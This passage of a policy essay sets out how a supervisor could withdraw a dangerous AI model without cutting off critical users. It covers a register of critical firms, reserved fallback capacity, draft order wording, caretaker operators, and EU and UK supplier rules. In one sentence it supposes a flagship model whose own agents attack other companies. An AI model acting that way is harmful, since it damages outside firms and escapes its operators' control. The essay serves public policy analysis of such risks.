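### The continuity part of an order

Suppose criminals keep getting around the safeguards on Developer A's flagship model, blocking their requests hasn't worked, and the supervisor decides to withdraw the model. Of the 5,000 firms that use it, 200 can't switch within 30 days.

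The supervisor first needs a register of critical users. It should cover firms whose failure could injure people or interrupt services such as payments and electricity. A video game studio that needed three months to switch might lose a lot of money, but it wouldn't belong on the register because nobody would be in danger. Each entry should name the task, the substitute, the switching time in the firm's last test and a contact who can be reached at night. Some of these firms reach the flagship through another company's application, so resellers would have to report them too. The supervisor should keep the register secret because attackers could use it as a list of targets.

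In this example, 50 of the 200 firms qualify, and 40 of those have tested a rival's model.

| Firms | What they use from the day of the order | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 that can switch within 30 days | Developer A's previous model | Until they choose something else |
| 150 that need longer but are not critical | Developer A's previous model | Until they choose something else |
| 40 critical firms with a tested substitute | A rival's model, on capacity reserved in advance | Up to 90 days, while they arrange their own contracts |
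| 10 critical firms without one | The flagship, under an exemption | 30 days, renewable once |

Falling back to the previous model takes few resources and works for nearly everyone, provided that model doesn't have the same fault. But switching automatically could do harm if the older model gave worse answers and nobody noticed. Each firm should therefore decide in advance whether its software will switch to the older model or stop with an error message.

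Reserved capacity matters because thousands of firms and millions of people may turn to the same rivals on the same day. If each of the 40 firms sends 150,000 requests a day and a chip can answer 20,000 a day, the firms need 300 chips in total. Keeping those chips ready at $2 an hour each costs about $5.3 million a year, or $10.5 million with double the capacity for busy hours. Developer A should pay, since the reserve protects the public against the developer's faults, and the larger sum is less than the cost of four days of computing for its successor model. Reserving the same doubled capacity for each of the 5,000 firms would cost about $1.3 billion a year, so the register has to be short.

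Giving notice is harder, because announcing that the flagship will close in 30 days gives criminals 30 more days to use it. The supervisor can avoid this by closing the flagship to the public at once and giving extra time only to firms on the register. If the withdrawal isn't urgent, for instance because the developer is retiring a model it can no longer maintain safely, everyone should get 30 days' notice.

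The ten exempted firms would send the flagship 1.5 million requests a day, compared with 300 million if each of its 30 million individual users sent ten. Commerce's June list of organisations allowed to use Mythos 5 is a precedent for such exemptions, but it covered only US organisations. A register that included foreign hospitals and power companies would be one way to provide the guaranteed access that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend.

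For Developer A, the continuity part of the order might read:

> Developer A shall immediately close its flagship to all users except the ten organisations in Annex 1. It shall tell every business customer about the closure within one hour, and either send that customer's requests to its previous model or return an error, as the customer has chosen. The organisations in Annex 1 may use the flagship for 30 days, only for the tasks listed there, and Developer A shall log every request. The supervisor may renew an exemption once, if the organisation shows that it has begun testing a substitute. Developer A shall make no profit from exempted use. The supervisor may end any exemption at once if the exempted use causes harm.

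This order assumes that Developer A can still run its older model. If the supervisor has revoked its licence or its engineers have left, someone else has to run the model, as the FDIC runs a bridge bank after a bank fails. A cloud company would be the obvious caretaker, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft already sell access to Anthropic's models on their own machines. Customers' fees would pay for the service, and the caretaker could repair safeguards but not train anything new. However, all three companies compete with Anthropic, and the caretaker would see how a rival's systems work. The supervisor should therefore bar staff on the project from working on the caretaker's own models, and end the arrangement after six months.

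### Rules for critical suppliers to finance

Financial regulators in Europe already require some of this planning. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. For critical functions, they also need an exit plan and a contract that obliges the supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period. European supervisors can designate a supplier as critical to the financial system and inspect it. Their first list, published in November 2025, has 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

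UK rules that took effect in January 2025 let the Treasury designate critical suppliers, which must then prepare for an orderly transfer if their service ends. A year later, the Treasury had designated none, and a committee of MPs urged it to designate major AI and cloud companies.

Under both sets of rules, regulators supervise designated suppliers directly but reach other AI developers mainly through the banks that buy from them. Neither set covers hospitals or power companies. The rules would also have been little help in June 2026, because a contractual transition period can't require a US company to break a US order. An order to withdraw a model therefore has to include its own transition period.

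The United States relies more on each bank's own judgement. Bank agencies revised their guidance on managing model risk in April 2026 but left out generative AI (Duffus and May, 2026, *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank’s AI?*).

### Whether exemptions protect the developer

Exemptions keep a model running after the supervisor has found it too dangerous to sell, and they could make its developer too important to restrict. In 1984 US officials protected all the depositors and creditors of Continental Illinois, including the uninsured, because they feared its collapse would bring down other banks. An AI developer could seek similar protection by selling to as many hospitals and payment companies as possible. Customers who expected an exemption would have little reason to test a substitute.

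Supporters of exemptions reply that officials won't dare to act without them. Duffus and May, who work for a company that sells compliance services to banks, argue that a kill switch "exists only on paper" if managers won't use it on a failing system because essential work would stop. In their company's survey of 230 US banking professionals, about 72 percent named either kill-switch procedures or reporting AI failures to regulators as the area where they felt least prepared.

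Commerce's June order is evidence against this reply, since officials shut down two models without any continuity plan. But those models were three days old, and officials would probably hesitate much longer before shutting down one that hospitals had used for a year.

The reply is convincing when the danger comes from who uses the model. Ten vetted firms are unlikely to include the criminals who broke into networks, so exempting them adds little risk. But if the model itself is the danger, as it would be if the flagship's own agents were attacking other companies, the supervisor should exempt nobody, because the next attack could start from a single exempted hospital. The ten firms would then have to work by hand or with simpler software, so every firm on the register needs a manual procedure as well as a substitute model.

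A statute can also stop the exempted group from growing. Developer A should not sell its flagship for a critical task until the customer has tested a substitute, and the ten existing exceptions should have a year to do the same. Each year, Developer A could switch the flagship off for a few hours on an announced date, with staff ready to restore it if a patient or a payment system was at risk. Any firm whose work stopped would have to fix its substitute and repeat the test within 60 days.
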